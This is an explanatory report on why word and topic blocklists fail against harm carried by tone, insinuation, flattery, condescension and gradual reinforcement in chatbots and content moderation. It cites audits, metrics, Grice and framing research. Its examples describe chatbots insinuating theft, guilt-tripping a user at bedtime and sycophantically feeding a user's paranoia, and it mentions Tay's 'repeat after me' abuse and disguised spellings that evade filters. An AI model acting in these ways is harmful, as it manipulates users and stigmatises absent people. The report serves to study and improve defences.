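# Why keyword and topic blocklists fail against harm carried by tone and framing

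## What is a content filter, and which harms contain no forbidden content?

A content filter is software that checks text and allows or blocks it. Social media companies run filters on posts and comments, and AI chatbot companies run them on both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The simplest kind is a keyword blocklist, a list of words or phrases that trigger a block or a flag wherever they appear. A topic blocklist blocks all discussion of certain subjects, whatever is said about them.

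Both kinds of list work only if harmful text contains something an operator can name in advance. Racial slurs and requests for bomb recipes generally do. Implicit harm does not, because no word or stated claim in the text is forbidden and a reader has to infer the harm from context. For example, a chatbot can feed a suspicion, or make a lonely person feel guilty for logging off, using only friendly, innocuous sentences.

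### Where filters sit

Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. A filter can act before the model, after it, or in effect inside it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a filtering service called Bedrock Guardrails, and its *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the usual order. The service first checks the user's message against every policy the customer has switched on. If the message matches one, the service discards the model's output and sends the user a stock message. Otherwise, the service checks the model's reply and, if it fails, replaces it with stock text or masks the sensitive parts.

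The model's own trained refusal comes between the two checks. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, so there is no separate component and no list to read. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse help with planning violence but to answer neutral questions about violence for historical or educational purposes, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). OpenAI runs classifiers, blocklists and human review alongside the model.

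*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) combines all of this in one pipeline. A filter named Jev scores each prompt for harmfulness and blocks those above an upper threshold. The rest go to the LLM, which may itself refuse. Jev then checks the reply only if the prompt's score fell in a middle band. This saves computing, but it also means that no filter checks the reply to a prompt that looks entirely innocent, so implicit harm in that reply can reach the user.

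The most common arrangement, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, is to block harmful requests before they reach the model and return a fixed refusal. Alternatives include adding a cautionary instruction before the model answers, or rewriting a harmful reply afterwards. An input filter can't catch harm that appears only in the answer, such as a reply to "good night" that makes the user feel guilty. Trained refusals may not help either, because they are responses to harmful requests and the user hasn't made one.

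### What lists and classifiers take as input

A keyword blocklist matches strings of letters, regardless of the surrounding sentence. AWS's version looks for exact matches in prompts and replies, according to *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. Customers can turn on a ready-made profanity list and add up to 10,000 entries of their own, each no longer than three words.

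A topic blocklist works from a description of a subject. Under AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, the customer supplies a name, a definition of at most 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. A bank might bar "Investment Advice" and give "Should I invest in gold?" as a sample. A model then checks whether a message belongs to the topic, so a question about shares can match without containing any listed phrase. AWS tells customers not to write exceptions into a definition. The entry covers anything said on the subject, which is one reason lists also block harmless speech.

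A classifier learns from examples labelled by people or other models, then assigns a category or score to a text. The filter in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both prompt and reply through models that cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each at one of four severity levels from safe to high (Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* gives the full scheme). AWS's topic filter also relies on a model, so the two types of filter are not sharply distinct technically, but a topic filter identifies what a text is about, while a harm classifier detects whether it is harmful in some way that the classifier's makers chose beforehand. Flattery is not among Microsoft's four categories. One flexible variant is the LLM judge, a large language model that labels text according to written criteria, so an operator can add a category by describing it.

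### What counts as harm

Harm here includes effects on the user, such as false beliefs, dependence and worsened distress, and effects on the people being discussed, such as stigma and suspicion. Those people usually don't see the conversation, so they cannot object or report it.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, classify the effects on users in more detail. A system does epistemic harm when it affirms false beliefs to remain agreeable, and affective harm when its fluent replies deepen distress or dependency. Relational harm occurs when a predictable artificial companion displaces human relationships, and autonomy harm occurs when reliance on the system weakens the user's judgement. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, accepts at least part of this wider view. The framework in its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists psychological effects and individual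 autonomy alongside physical, economic and societal harm.

Such effects depend on who is reading. Xu and colleagues point out that the same empathic sentence may console one user, entrap another and reinforce a delusion in a third. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) make a similar point about validation in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. Validation can support a user in a benign situation and do harm in a dangerous one. A filter that checks only the wording therefore lacks some of the information needed to judge whether a sentence will do harm.

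### Four carriers of harm

Suppose an operator uses two fairly strict blocklists. The word list contains profanity, slurs and the common terms for weapons, drugs, sex and suicide. The topic list bars violence, self-harm, hate speech, sexual content, illegal drugs, and medical and investment advice. The following invented examples all pass both lists.

Insinuation conveys a claim without stating it, so that the speaker can deny having made it. Suppose a chatbot helping with a club newsletter proposes, "Funny how the money troubles began the month Daniel took over the accounts. I'm sure there's a good explanation." The words are ordinary, and so is the topic, a club's bookkeeping. Readers are left to infer the accusation of theft, and the second sentence makes it easier to deny. Framing is a related technique that selects and words facts to favour one judgement.

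Affect covers warmth, flattery and guilt. Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot, one marketed as a friend or partner, that it is time for bed. The chatbot replies, "Already? I've been looking forward to this all day. It's fine, I'll just wait here until you're back." *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for manipulative AI behaviour, classes language designed to provoke guilt, shame or panic as emotional harm. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) includes implied hurt at being left in its typology of farewell tactics. Flattery often takes the form of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user regardless of merit.

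Adding "emotional manipulation" to the operator's topic list probably wouldn't help much, because a topic filter matches what a text is about. The reply above is about bedtime, so the filter would likely miss it. The filter would be more likely to block a message from somebody asking how to leave a controlling partner, which is more clearly about emotional manipulation.

Some harm comes from how a thing is said. A chatbot drafting a charity appeal might write, "These humble families have so little, yet they never stop smiling. With a few budgeting tips from people like us, they could turn their lives around." The tone is friendly, and a blocklist would catch the line only if the operator banned poverty as a subject, which would block the charity and the families too. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos, 2026) uses a scheme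 of seven subtypes of such language, and the line fits at least two: it praises hardship as beautiful and offers a shallow solution to a deep problem. The scheme comes from *Don't Patronize Me!* (2020), a dataset of news excerpts, which links this kind of writing to stereotypes and to a picture of whole communities as passive people awaiting a saviour.

Style can also mislead users. LLMs can produce citations, neat structure and a confident tone even when the content is wrong, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that users may mistake this polish for reliability.

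Cumulative reinforcement occurs when many messages, each acceptable alone, strengthen a belief, feeling or dependence. A user complains that his sister forgot his birthday, and the chatbot replies: "You know her better than anyone. Trust your instincts." As a single reply, this is bland, even kind. Three hundred messages later, the user believes his sister is working with the neighbours to drive him out of his home, and the chatbot has answered each new suspicion with some version of the same reply. The last reply passes the blocklists as the first did, because the wording has barely changed and the subject is still family.

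The carriers of harm often occur together, in real cases as well as invented ones. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) recounts the death by suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy who had grown deeply attached to a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI. When he asked the chatbot what it would think if he "could come home right now", it replied, "please do, my sweet king". Neither message contains a word that a blocklist would plausibly include. The meaning of the exchange came from the romance and the earlier talk of leaving this world.

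### One message, a whole conversation, or change over time

How much text a filter should judge at once is a separate question from what kind of filter it is. A message-level classifier is a model that scores one message, or one prompt and its reply, for harm. In principle, that is enough text to catch the insinuation about Daniel, but not the harm in the sister example, because the message there is harmless in most conversations where it could appear.

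Conversation-level moderation gives one verdict on a whole conversation, based on the transcript or a summary of it. A reader with all three hundred messages can notice that the chatbot never disagreed. Earlier text can also change what a later message means. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that seem ordinary alone but look different beside earlier signs of distress. Sometimes those signs are in another conversation, and for rare, serious cases OpenAI has a model write short notes that record the relevant facts for later conversations. Anthropic uses layered, account-level summaries to find computer misuse that shows up only in aggregate.

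Trajectory-level moderation updates a risk score at every turn and acts on how the score changes. Suppose the scores in one four-turn conversation are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and those in another are the same numbers in reverse. Both conversations average 0.5, but the first user is getting worse while the second is calming down. A careful reader of the full transcripts would also notice this, though perhaps only after the conversation had ended, whereas a running score can prompt action at the third turn.

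Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that a single affectionate or sycophantic reply may be benign, while repeated or escalating ones may not be. Their detectors therefore look for eight narrowly defined behaviours in each reply, rather than judging whether the reply is psychologically harmful, which depends on facts about the user that the filter lacks. One of these behaviours is attachment reinforcement, where the chatbot presents the user's continued presence as meeting its own emotional needs. The detections can then be added up over the conversation. *AERIC* (2026) instead tracks change within a single reply as the model generates it, on the grounds that a reply can drift towards harm while staying polite and supportive in tone.

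### How to count a filter's mistakes

A filter can miss something harmful or flag something harmless, and a single overall score may not show which mistake it makes. In a made-up example, a filter checks 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of harmful cases that the detector catches, is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is 16 of 65, or about 25%. The detector catches most harmful cases and flags few harmless ones, but about three in four of its flags are false alarms.

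The reason is the base rate, the share of checked conversations that are harmful, which here is 2%. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, the same recall and false positive rate would give 400 correct alarms and 25 false ones, a precision of 94%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide when harm is rare. In Google's example, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate if the rare class makes up 1% of cases, but it is useless. Researchers often also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.38 in the table.

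All of these figures assume a fixed threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. Lowering the threshold usually catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Google's *Classification* describes AUROC as the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. If two harmful conversations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six possible pairs. The harmful conversation has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a detector with a high AUROC can still produce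 mostly false alarms when the base rate is low.

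## How do word and topic lists decide, and how often are they wrong?

A keyword blocklist checks whether a message contains any of its entries. It produces no score, so an operator who wants fewer mistakes has no threshold to adjust and can change only the entries or the rule for what counts as a match.

### How matching works

Before comparing a message with the list, a filter usually normalises it, removing differences that shouldn't affect the result. *Denied words*, a help page for the chatbot platform ingenious.ai, describes a filter that ignores capitals and punctuation, so the entry "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!". A banned-phrase setting from Google can ignore accents too, so "cafe" matches "café".

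Normalising works only on variations that somebody anticipated. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested some common disguises on AutoMod, a moderation tool that the live-streaming site Twitch gives its streamers. They had a language model write sentences around 50 sensitive words and phrases. AutoMod caught all of them in their ordinary spelling, but only 42% with a phonetic misspelling, 22% with added spaces and 4% with asterisks replacing some letters. It did better on a few notorious terms, such as the n-word, which it recognised in every disguise except reversed spelling.

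After normalising the text, the filter compares it with the list. Google Cloud's *Dialogflow CX V3 API*, a toolkit for building chatbots, matches substrings by default, so the entry "foo" matches the longer word "afoobar". Customers can choose whole-word matching instead, and then "foo" matches "a foo bar" but not "foobar".

Substring matching catches compounds and plurals without extra entries, but it also catches innocent words that contain a listed string. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe, a town in England, from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscenity. This kind of error is still called the Scunthorpe problem. *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* (Veale, 2024) describes the same fault in WordFilter, a list of about 70 entries that the programmer Darius Kazemi wrote for automated Twitter accounts. WordFilter blocks "Scunthorpe", "snigger"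 and "homology". These errors hardly matter for Kazemi's purpose, since a bot can discard a sentence and generate another, but they matter more to a person whose message disappears.

Whole-word matching avoids the Scunthorpe problem but misses variants of a listed word. On the ingenious.ai platform, "crypto" doesn't match "cryptography", so the operator has to list every form separately.

Topic blocklists avoid Scunthorpe errors because they filter by a message's theme, and AWS advises customers against using them to catch names or single words. But they can block requests for help along with harmful messages on the same topic. If an operator bans eating disorders as a topic, a filter that works as intended blocks both "How do I hide from my mother that I've stopped eating?" and "How do I tell my mother that I've stopped eating?" AWS's rule against exceptions means the operator can't define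 the topic as "eating disorders, except requests for help".

### Same words, opposite meaning

Spelling and word boundaries are engineering problems, and better matching can reduce them. The main weakness of keyword lists is logical. Compare two invented comments:

- "The Muslims are not the problem, the bigots are."
- "The bigots are not the problem, the Muslims are."

The two sentences contain the same nine words in a different order. A filter that checks only which words are present must treat them alike. Whatever its list contains, it gets exactly one of them wrong, either by letting the attack through or by blocking the defence.

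Operators can also list phrases, which capture a little of the word order. The entry "bigots are not" would block the attack and pass the defence, but it would also block "bigots are not welcome here".

Even a blocklist made of long phrases can't block an attack without also blocking messages that quote it. The reply "Please stop saying 'immigrants are scum'" contains the whole of the attack "Immigrants are scum", so any entry that matches the attack also matches the reply. The same is true of a denial ("It isn't true that immigrants are scum") and a plea for support ("A man on the bus told me immigrants are scum, and I can't stop shaking"). The added words change the meaning, but they can't cancel the match, because every entry in a blocklist is a reason to block.

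An operator might add exceptions, such as allowing any message that includes "stop saying". That would also allow "Stop saying we should be polite. Immigrants are scum." Like the blocklist, the exception checks only for words, so it can wrongly allow a message just as the blocklist can wrongly block one.

Could a longer list help? Here is what happens to four invented comments when an operator adds one word.

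| Comment | Harmful? | List: "scum" | List: "scum", "zoo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are scum." | Yes | Blocked | Blocked |
| "He called us scum and I cried all evening." | No | Blocked | Blocked |
| "Immigrants belong in a zoo." | Yes | Passed | Blocked |
| "The zoo is free on Sundays." | No | Passed | Blocked |

Recall rises from 50% to 100%, and so does the false positive rate. Real proportions would be less extreme, but a new entry can never unblock anything, so neither rate can fall as the list grows. An addition adds no false positives only if the new word never occurs in harmless messages. Some slurs come close to that, and operators list those first. The remaining harm uses ordinary vocabulary, so every further entry is a word that people also need for harmless messages.

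Coca-Cola blocked a wide range of words in 2016, when it let the public add captions to animated images for an advertising campaign. The technology writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the company's app to see which words it would reject. As Veale recounts, they included "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Few of the rejected words were offensive alone, but a prankster could have combined them into something offensive.

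Even a list of that size can't catch offence that comes from combining acceptable words. Another of Kazemi's bots made jokes by swapping names between news headlines, so all its words came from newspapers. Some of the jokes still read as mockery of transgender people, as when a man's name landed in a headline about a woman's red-carpet dress. Kazemi responded by barring swaps between men and women, a restriction on how words combine that a list of banned words can't impose.

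### The minimal-pair test

A minimal pair is two texts that differ as little as possible but deserve opposite verdicts. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test for hate speech filters, on this idea. They first interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, several of whom complained that moderation systems penalised people for quoting abuse to condemn it. The test has 3,728 short cases. Eighteen groups of cases express hate in different ways, including without a slur (one template is "belong in a zoo"), and eleven groups are harmless contrasts, such as "I love immigrants" in place of "I hate immigrants".

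The four systems in the original experiment were trained models, not lists, but several of their mistakes were ones a list would make. Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, correctly labelled 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It had learned more than a list of rude words, because it passed 98% of the harmless swearing. But it correctly labelled only 3.8% of negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 15.6% of comments that quoted hate to denounce it. A rival product, SiftNinja, got 96.2% of the negated hate right because it labelled nearly everything harmless, and it caught only 9% of the hateful cases.

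These results are about six years old and are a poor guide to current models. They still show that training on examples doesn't automatically fix the fault. If certain words nearly always accompany hate in the training data, a model can learn to rely on those words and behave like a word list.

### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Something similar seems to have happened at Twitch. AutoMod uses machine learning, but a blocklist appears to run before it, because some messages, most of them containing particular slurs, vanished before AutoMod processed them. Since AutoMod is not a pure keyword filter, its errors don't directly show how often such a filter is wrong. Shukla and colleagues still measured how much it depended on words.

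Researchers set up channels that nobody else could see and had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets. They switched on every filter for discriminatory content at its strictest level. AutoMod holds each comment it flags until a human moderator allows or rejects it.

| Dataset | Hateful material | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
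| DynaHate | Comments people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate written by a language model | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Implicit hate from Twitter | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful comments, and 94% of those in the Implicit Hate Corpus. Its DynaHate result is in some ways worse, because it flagged hateful and harmless comments at the same rate, so a flag gave no information about whether a comment was hateful.

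Language models could recognise much of the hate that AutoMod missed. On a balanced sample of 10,000 comments, AutoMod caught 24% of the hate, while seven openly available models with Twitch's own guidelines in their instructions each caught at least 72%.

Two further experiments point to slurs and other sensitive words as the explanation. In the first, the researchers took 110 offensive comments that AutoMod had passed, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced the ordinary name of the group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The comments were already offensive before the change, often as jokes based on a stereotype.

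The second experiment tested how often AutoMod blocks messages that Twitch's rules allow. The rules permit sensitive terms in an empowering or educational context, so the researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to use them in supportive or informative statements. One was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way", and another was a call to educate people about the dangers of the terrorist group ISIS. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest.

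The researchers picked the phrases because they were sensitive, so those two percentages don't estimate how much ordinary chat AutoMod blocks. The 16% in the table is a better guide to how often it blocks harmless comments generally, though that figure comes from test data full of talk about minorities. The experiment does show that AutoMod almost always blocked harmless messages containing phrases of this kind, even when their purpose was supportive or educational.

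A blocklist also protects a group better when its abusers favour a well-known slur than when they prefer innuendo. With the filter for race and religion switched off, the blocklist in front of AutoMod accounted for 37.4% of the recall on hate against Black people, but 6.1% for hate against Jews and 8.6% for hate against Muslims. Shukla and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the n-word, which was very common among the messages that vanished.

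### Who gets blocked by mistake

People who suffer abuse, and those who defend them, are the most likely to use its vocabulary without meaning harm. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate. The services over-blocked replies to hate speech, slurs that a group had reclaimed for its own use, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. In one test, Google's service received 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jews and flagged 385 of the 400, which means it flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

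Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Heung and colleagues in which wrongful removal of disability-related content led people to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms.

For chatbots, the available evidence is mostly user complaints. Researchers at the University of Chicago, led by Lan Gao, studied the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about their moderation. Users generally thought the tools blocked obviously malicious material well. But novelists described blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories, and artists reported problems with ambiguous words. One user grew so wary of arbitrary warnings that they stopped using the tool. People with a grievance are more likely to post about moderation, so the study can't provide an error rate. Users also often couldn't tell whether a list, a classifier or the model's own training had stopped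 them.

The claim that topic bans silence people seeking help is based more on reasoning than on measurement. The two audits tested hate speech filters, and neither measured how often topic bans block people in distress. It is still unclear how many people are blocked or what they do next.

### Word lists applied to training data

Developers also use word lists earlier, to clean the text a model learns from. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-Guide*, compared this with other ways of making a model less toxic, meaning less prone to insults, slurs and demeaning remarks. For word filtering, they removed every training document that contained an entry on a public list of obscene words and put clean text in its place. They then had the trained model continue each of a set of opening phrases 25 times, and used automatic classifiers to identify toxic continuations. The table gives the share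 of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation, for a model with about a billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers).

| Method | What it does | Explicit toxicity | Implicit toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 59.1% | 56.3% |
| Word filtering | Replaces training documents that contain a listed word | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| Toxicity filtering | Replaces training documents that a classifier scores as toxic | 35.7% | 41.0% |
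| DPO | Trains the finished model further on pairs of better and worse replies | 43.3% | 40.6% |
| RAD | Steers the choice of words during writing with a second model | 13.8% | 27.8% |
| IF-Guide | Finds the training words that promote toxic output and penalises the model for predicting them | 6.5% | 23.0% |

Word filtering was the weakest method in both columns, but it still cut the rate of implicit toxicity by about a fifth, compared with a quarter for explicit toxicity. This is probably because documents full of obscenities also contain a good deal of politely worded contempt, so removing those documents removes some of the contempt too. A filter on live messages benefits much less from this overlap, because a politely worded message usually contains no obscenities.

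Every method except DPO was less effective against implicit toxicity than against explicit toxicity. IF-Guide reduced explicit toxicity by a factor of 9 but implicit toxicity by a factor of only 2.4. It also made the model somewhat worse at ordinary language, as the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.9% to 46.4%, compared with 49.8% after word filtering. The models were tiny by commercial standards. Coalson and colleagues also acknowledge that automatic classifiers have trouble with subtle toxicity, so the implicit figures are less certain than the explicit ones.

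### The case for keeping lists

Veale is scathing about blocklists but argues that every system that generates new text should have one. His example is Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from the people it talked to, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users fed it abuse, often after the words "repeat after me", and it was soon denying the Holocaust and posting racial slurs that even a crude filter would have caught. Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours.

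A keyword list also requires no model and very little computing, which is useful in a live chat where messages have to appear at once. It is predictable too, because the same message gets the same result every time, whereas users in the Chicago study complained that identical requests to AI tools got different results.

When a list makes a mistake, the operator can find the entry responsible and delete it. Outsiders can sometimes identify entries almost as easily. Bogost mapped Coca-Cola's list using only a dictionary, whereas Shukla and colleagues had to run a series of experiments to work out what AutoMod was reacting to. But operators usually keep their lists secret, because anyone who knows the entries can avoid them, so in practice mainly the operator benefits from a list being easy to inspect.

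Lists work best when the operator knows in advance what to look for and context makes little difference. AWS, for example, suggests its word filter for the names of competitors and their products. OpenAI's detection layer most similar to a blocklist is hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Neither tool makes the final decision about an account. OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems can pick up a signal without fully capturing intent, so trained staff read conversations in context, but only after something has flagged them.

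## How do insinuation and framing harm without a forbidden word?

A blocklist passes the remark about Daniel and the club accounts because the accusation of theft is only implied. Readers infer it predictably enough for a writer to rely on it. The philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of inference, and later philosophers have built on his account to explain how a speaker can convey a message and still deny having meant it.

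### From what is said to what is meant

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives an example in which A asks B how their friend C is getting on in his job at a bank. B replies that C is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". With those last words, B has said, in Grice's strict sense, only that C hasn't been to prison. The suggestion that C might be dishonest is an implicature, a meaning that the hearer works out from the fact that B chose to say this in this context.

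To work it out, the hearer assumes that people in conversation are normally trying to be helpful. Grice calls this the cooperative principle and divides it into maxims, such as giving enough information, having evidence for what you say, being relevant and being clear. A can then reason as follows:

1. Prison has nothing to do with the question, so B seems to have broken the maxim of relevance. But B shows no sign of having stopped cooperating.
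2. The remark would be relevant if B thought C might be tempted to steal.
3. B knows that A can work this out and has done nothing to prevent it. So B is suggesting that C is potentially dishonest.

People rarely go through these steps consciously, and Grice requires only that they could.

Leaving something out can have the same effect. Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a former pupil who wants a job in philosophy. The teacher praises the pupil's English and attendance and writes nothing else. Since the teacher must know how good the pupil is at philosophy and that the reader wants to be told, the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at it. *The innuendo effect* (2012) reports experiments in which people drew negative conclusions about whatever a positive description left out. Those conclusions affected whether they thought the person described would suit their group.

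### Why the speaker can deny it

An implicature can be false even when everything the speaker said is true. B can therefore withdraw the suggestion without retracting the remark, by adding "not that he'd ever steal anything". B can also say the remark meant something else. Grice points out that the prison remark might mean that C's colleagues are treacherous enough to get him into trouble.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, explains why denying an insinuation can work even when nobody believes the denial. A hearer uses unspoken assumptions about the situation to infer the risky message from the harmless literal one, and the speaker denies it by pretending that other assumptions applied. Camp quotes a 1926 newspaper report about Detroit bank robbers who asked a cashier about his children, remarked on his nice little family, and wondered whether it wouldn't be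 a pity if anything happened to break it up. The cashier understood the threat, but the robbers' literal words expressed only concern.

Camp argues that a speaker can credibly deny an insinuation only if another reasonable interpretation would make the remark a sensible thing to say. Her test is how a reasonable hearer would take the words in context, whatever the speaker claims to have meant. She rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that nobody can ever establish that a speaker insinuated something because only the speaker knows what they intended. Her standard is convenient for chatbots because a moderator can apply it without deciding whether a chatbot has intentions.

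One of Camp's main examples is a dispute about context. In 2017 President Trump spoke privately to James Comey, the director of the FBI, about an investigation into Michael Flynn, and said, "I hope you can let this go." Comey took this as an instruction. At a Senate hearing, Senator James Risch read out the 28 words that Comey had written down and observed that none of them was an order. Comey agreed, but he had inferred an order from the circumstances. He was alone with the president, he knew the subject and the man, and a long silence followed. A filter that receives only the 28 words can confirm that they contain no explicit order, but it has none of the evidence from which Comey inferred one.

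Insinuation is awkward to challenge. Anyone who objects has to state the accusation, and the speaker can answer, "You said it, not me." Moderators face the same problem when they have to explain why they removed a message. People may also let a remark pass to avoid a fight. MIT News describes work by the philosopher Sam Berstler on groups that keep their official dealings courteous while expressing resentment informally, because open criticism would cause more conflict than they want. If people do let such remarks pass, user reports probably miss a good deal of insinuation.

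### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is a phrase with a second meaning that only some listeners catch. Jennifer Saul's *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018) distinguishes overt dog whistles, which their target audience consciously recognises, from covert ones, which influence people who don't notice them.

Jennifer Saul's example of an overt dog whistle is from George W. Bush's 2003 State of the Union speech, which referred to the "wonder-working power" of the American people's goodness and faith. Most listeners heard a routine uplifting line. Fundamentalist Christians recognised a favourite phrase for the power of Christ, and learned at the least that Bush knew their religious language. Nothing about this message is hateful, but a speaker can use the same method to reassure an audience that shares a prejudice.

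Covert dog whistles are harder to explain as implicature, because hearers don't work out an implied meaning. Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley (2005) asked one group of Americans whether they would rather spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programmes. A second group got the same question, but about "violent inner city criminals". In the first group, answers were unrelated to racial attitudes. In the second, people who held negative stereotypes of Black Americans and thought the justice system racially fair were more likely to choose prisons, and people with the opposite views were more likely to reject them. The phrase made people's existing opinions about race relevant to a question about budgets.

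Saul reports a similar result for "government spending". Nicholas Valentino and colleagues (2002) showed people versions of a campaign advertisement that attacked wasteful spending, with the same script but different pictures. Racial attitudes had more influence on which candidate people preferred even when the pictures were neutral, such as the Statue of Liberty and medical files. The link disappeared when the pictures contradicted the stereotype, such as by showing Black families during the lines about hard-working people. Because the script was the same, no list of words could separate the versions. Banning "government spending" would also block discussion of a large part of politics.

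People also repeat dog whistles without knowing it. In the 1988 presidential campaign, supporters of George H. W. Bush ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who committed rape and assault while on temporary release. It never mentioned race, but it showed his photograph. News programmes then replayed it in reports on crime and negative campaigning, which spread its effect much further than the original broadcast had. Language models could do something similar, because dog whistles may get into their training text, as *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) warns.

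### Changing a judgement with the facts held fixed

Framing doesn't need a hidden message. In *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*, Robert Entman (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent to promote a particular definition of a problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. Framing therefore works partly by leaving things out.

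The best-known demonstration of framing comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They told students that an unusual disease would probably kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes described in terms of lives saved, and another of 155 read them described in terms of deaths.

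| Wording | Certain option | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 72% | One-third chance that 600 people will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will be | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 22% | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 people will | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so the two certain options describe the same outcome, and so do the two gambles. Both versions are accurate, yet the share of students choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths.

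David Mandel (2014) questioned whether readers treat the two versions as equivalent. They may understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option better than one that saves exactly 200. When Mandel wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. If he is right, the original result depends partly on implicature. Even so, true statements led people to different choices, which is what matters for a filter.

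In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues had students read newspaper headlines about people they had never heard of and give their impressions of each person. Some headlines made an accusation ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), some asked a question ("Is Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia?"), some denied a link, and some were neutral, reporting only that the person had arrived in the city. The question hurt students' impressions of the person nearly as much as the accusation did. Even the denial left a worse impression than the neutral headline. In a second experiment, readers discounted accusations from a disreputable newspaper, but the source mattered less for questions.

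As discussed earlier, a blocklist should not treat the attack "linked with the Mafia" and the denial "not linked with the Mafia" as the same. But these results show that a denial nobody asked for can also do harm.

*Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) proposes that a question can count against someone because observers apply the rules of conversation, as in Grice's reasoning. People don't normally ask such questions without a reason, so observers infer that the questioner had some evidence and treat the question itself as weak evidence. A chatbot that asks, "Has your sister ever lied to you about money?" may plant a suspicion in the same way, although these experiments used human questioners.

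Beliefs that people reach through hints may also last longer. The psychologists Patrick Rich and Maria Zaragoza gave people different versions of a news story about a crime at a house. One accused the owner's son, and another mentioned only that the son was paying off gambling debts. According to Pacific Standard's *The Danger of Impartial Reporting*, readers of the insinuating version were more likely to assume he was guilty. *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, also in Pacific Standard, quotes the psychologists' conclusion that implied misinformation is harder to eradicate than misinformation stated directly. The suggested reason is that people hold more firmly to conclusions they worked out themselves. If so, a correction added after an insinuating reply may not undo much of the damage.

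### What a detector would need to know

Grice lists what a hearer uses to work out an implicature: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both sides share all of this. A keyword blocklist checks only the spelling of words. Three of the things it leaves out matter most for the cases above.

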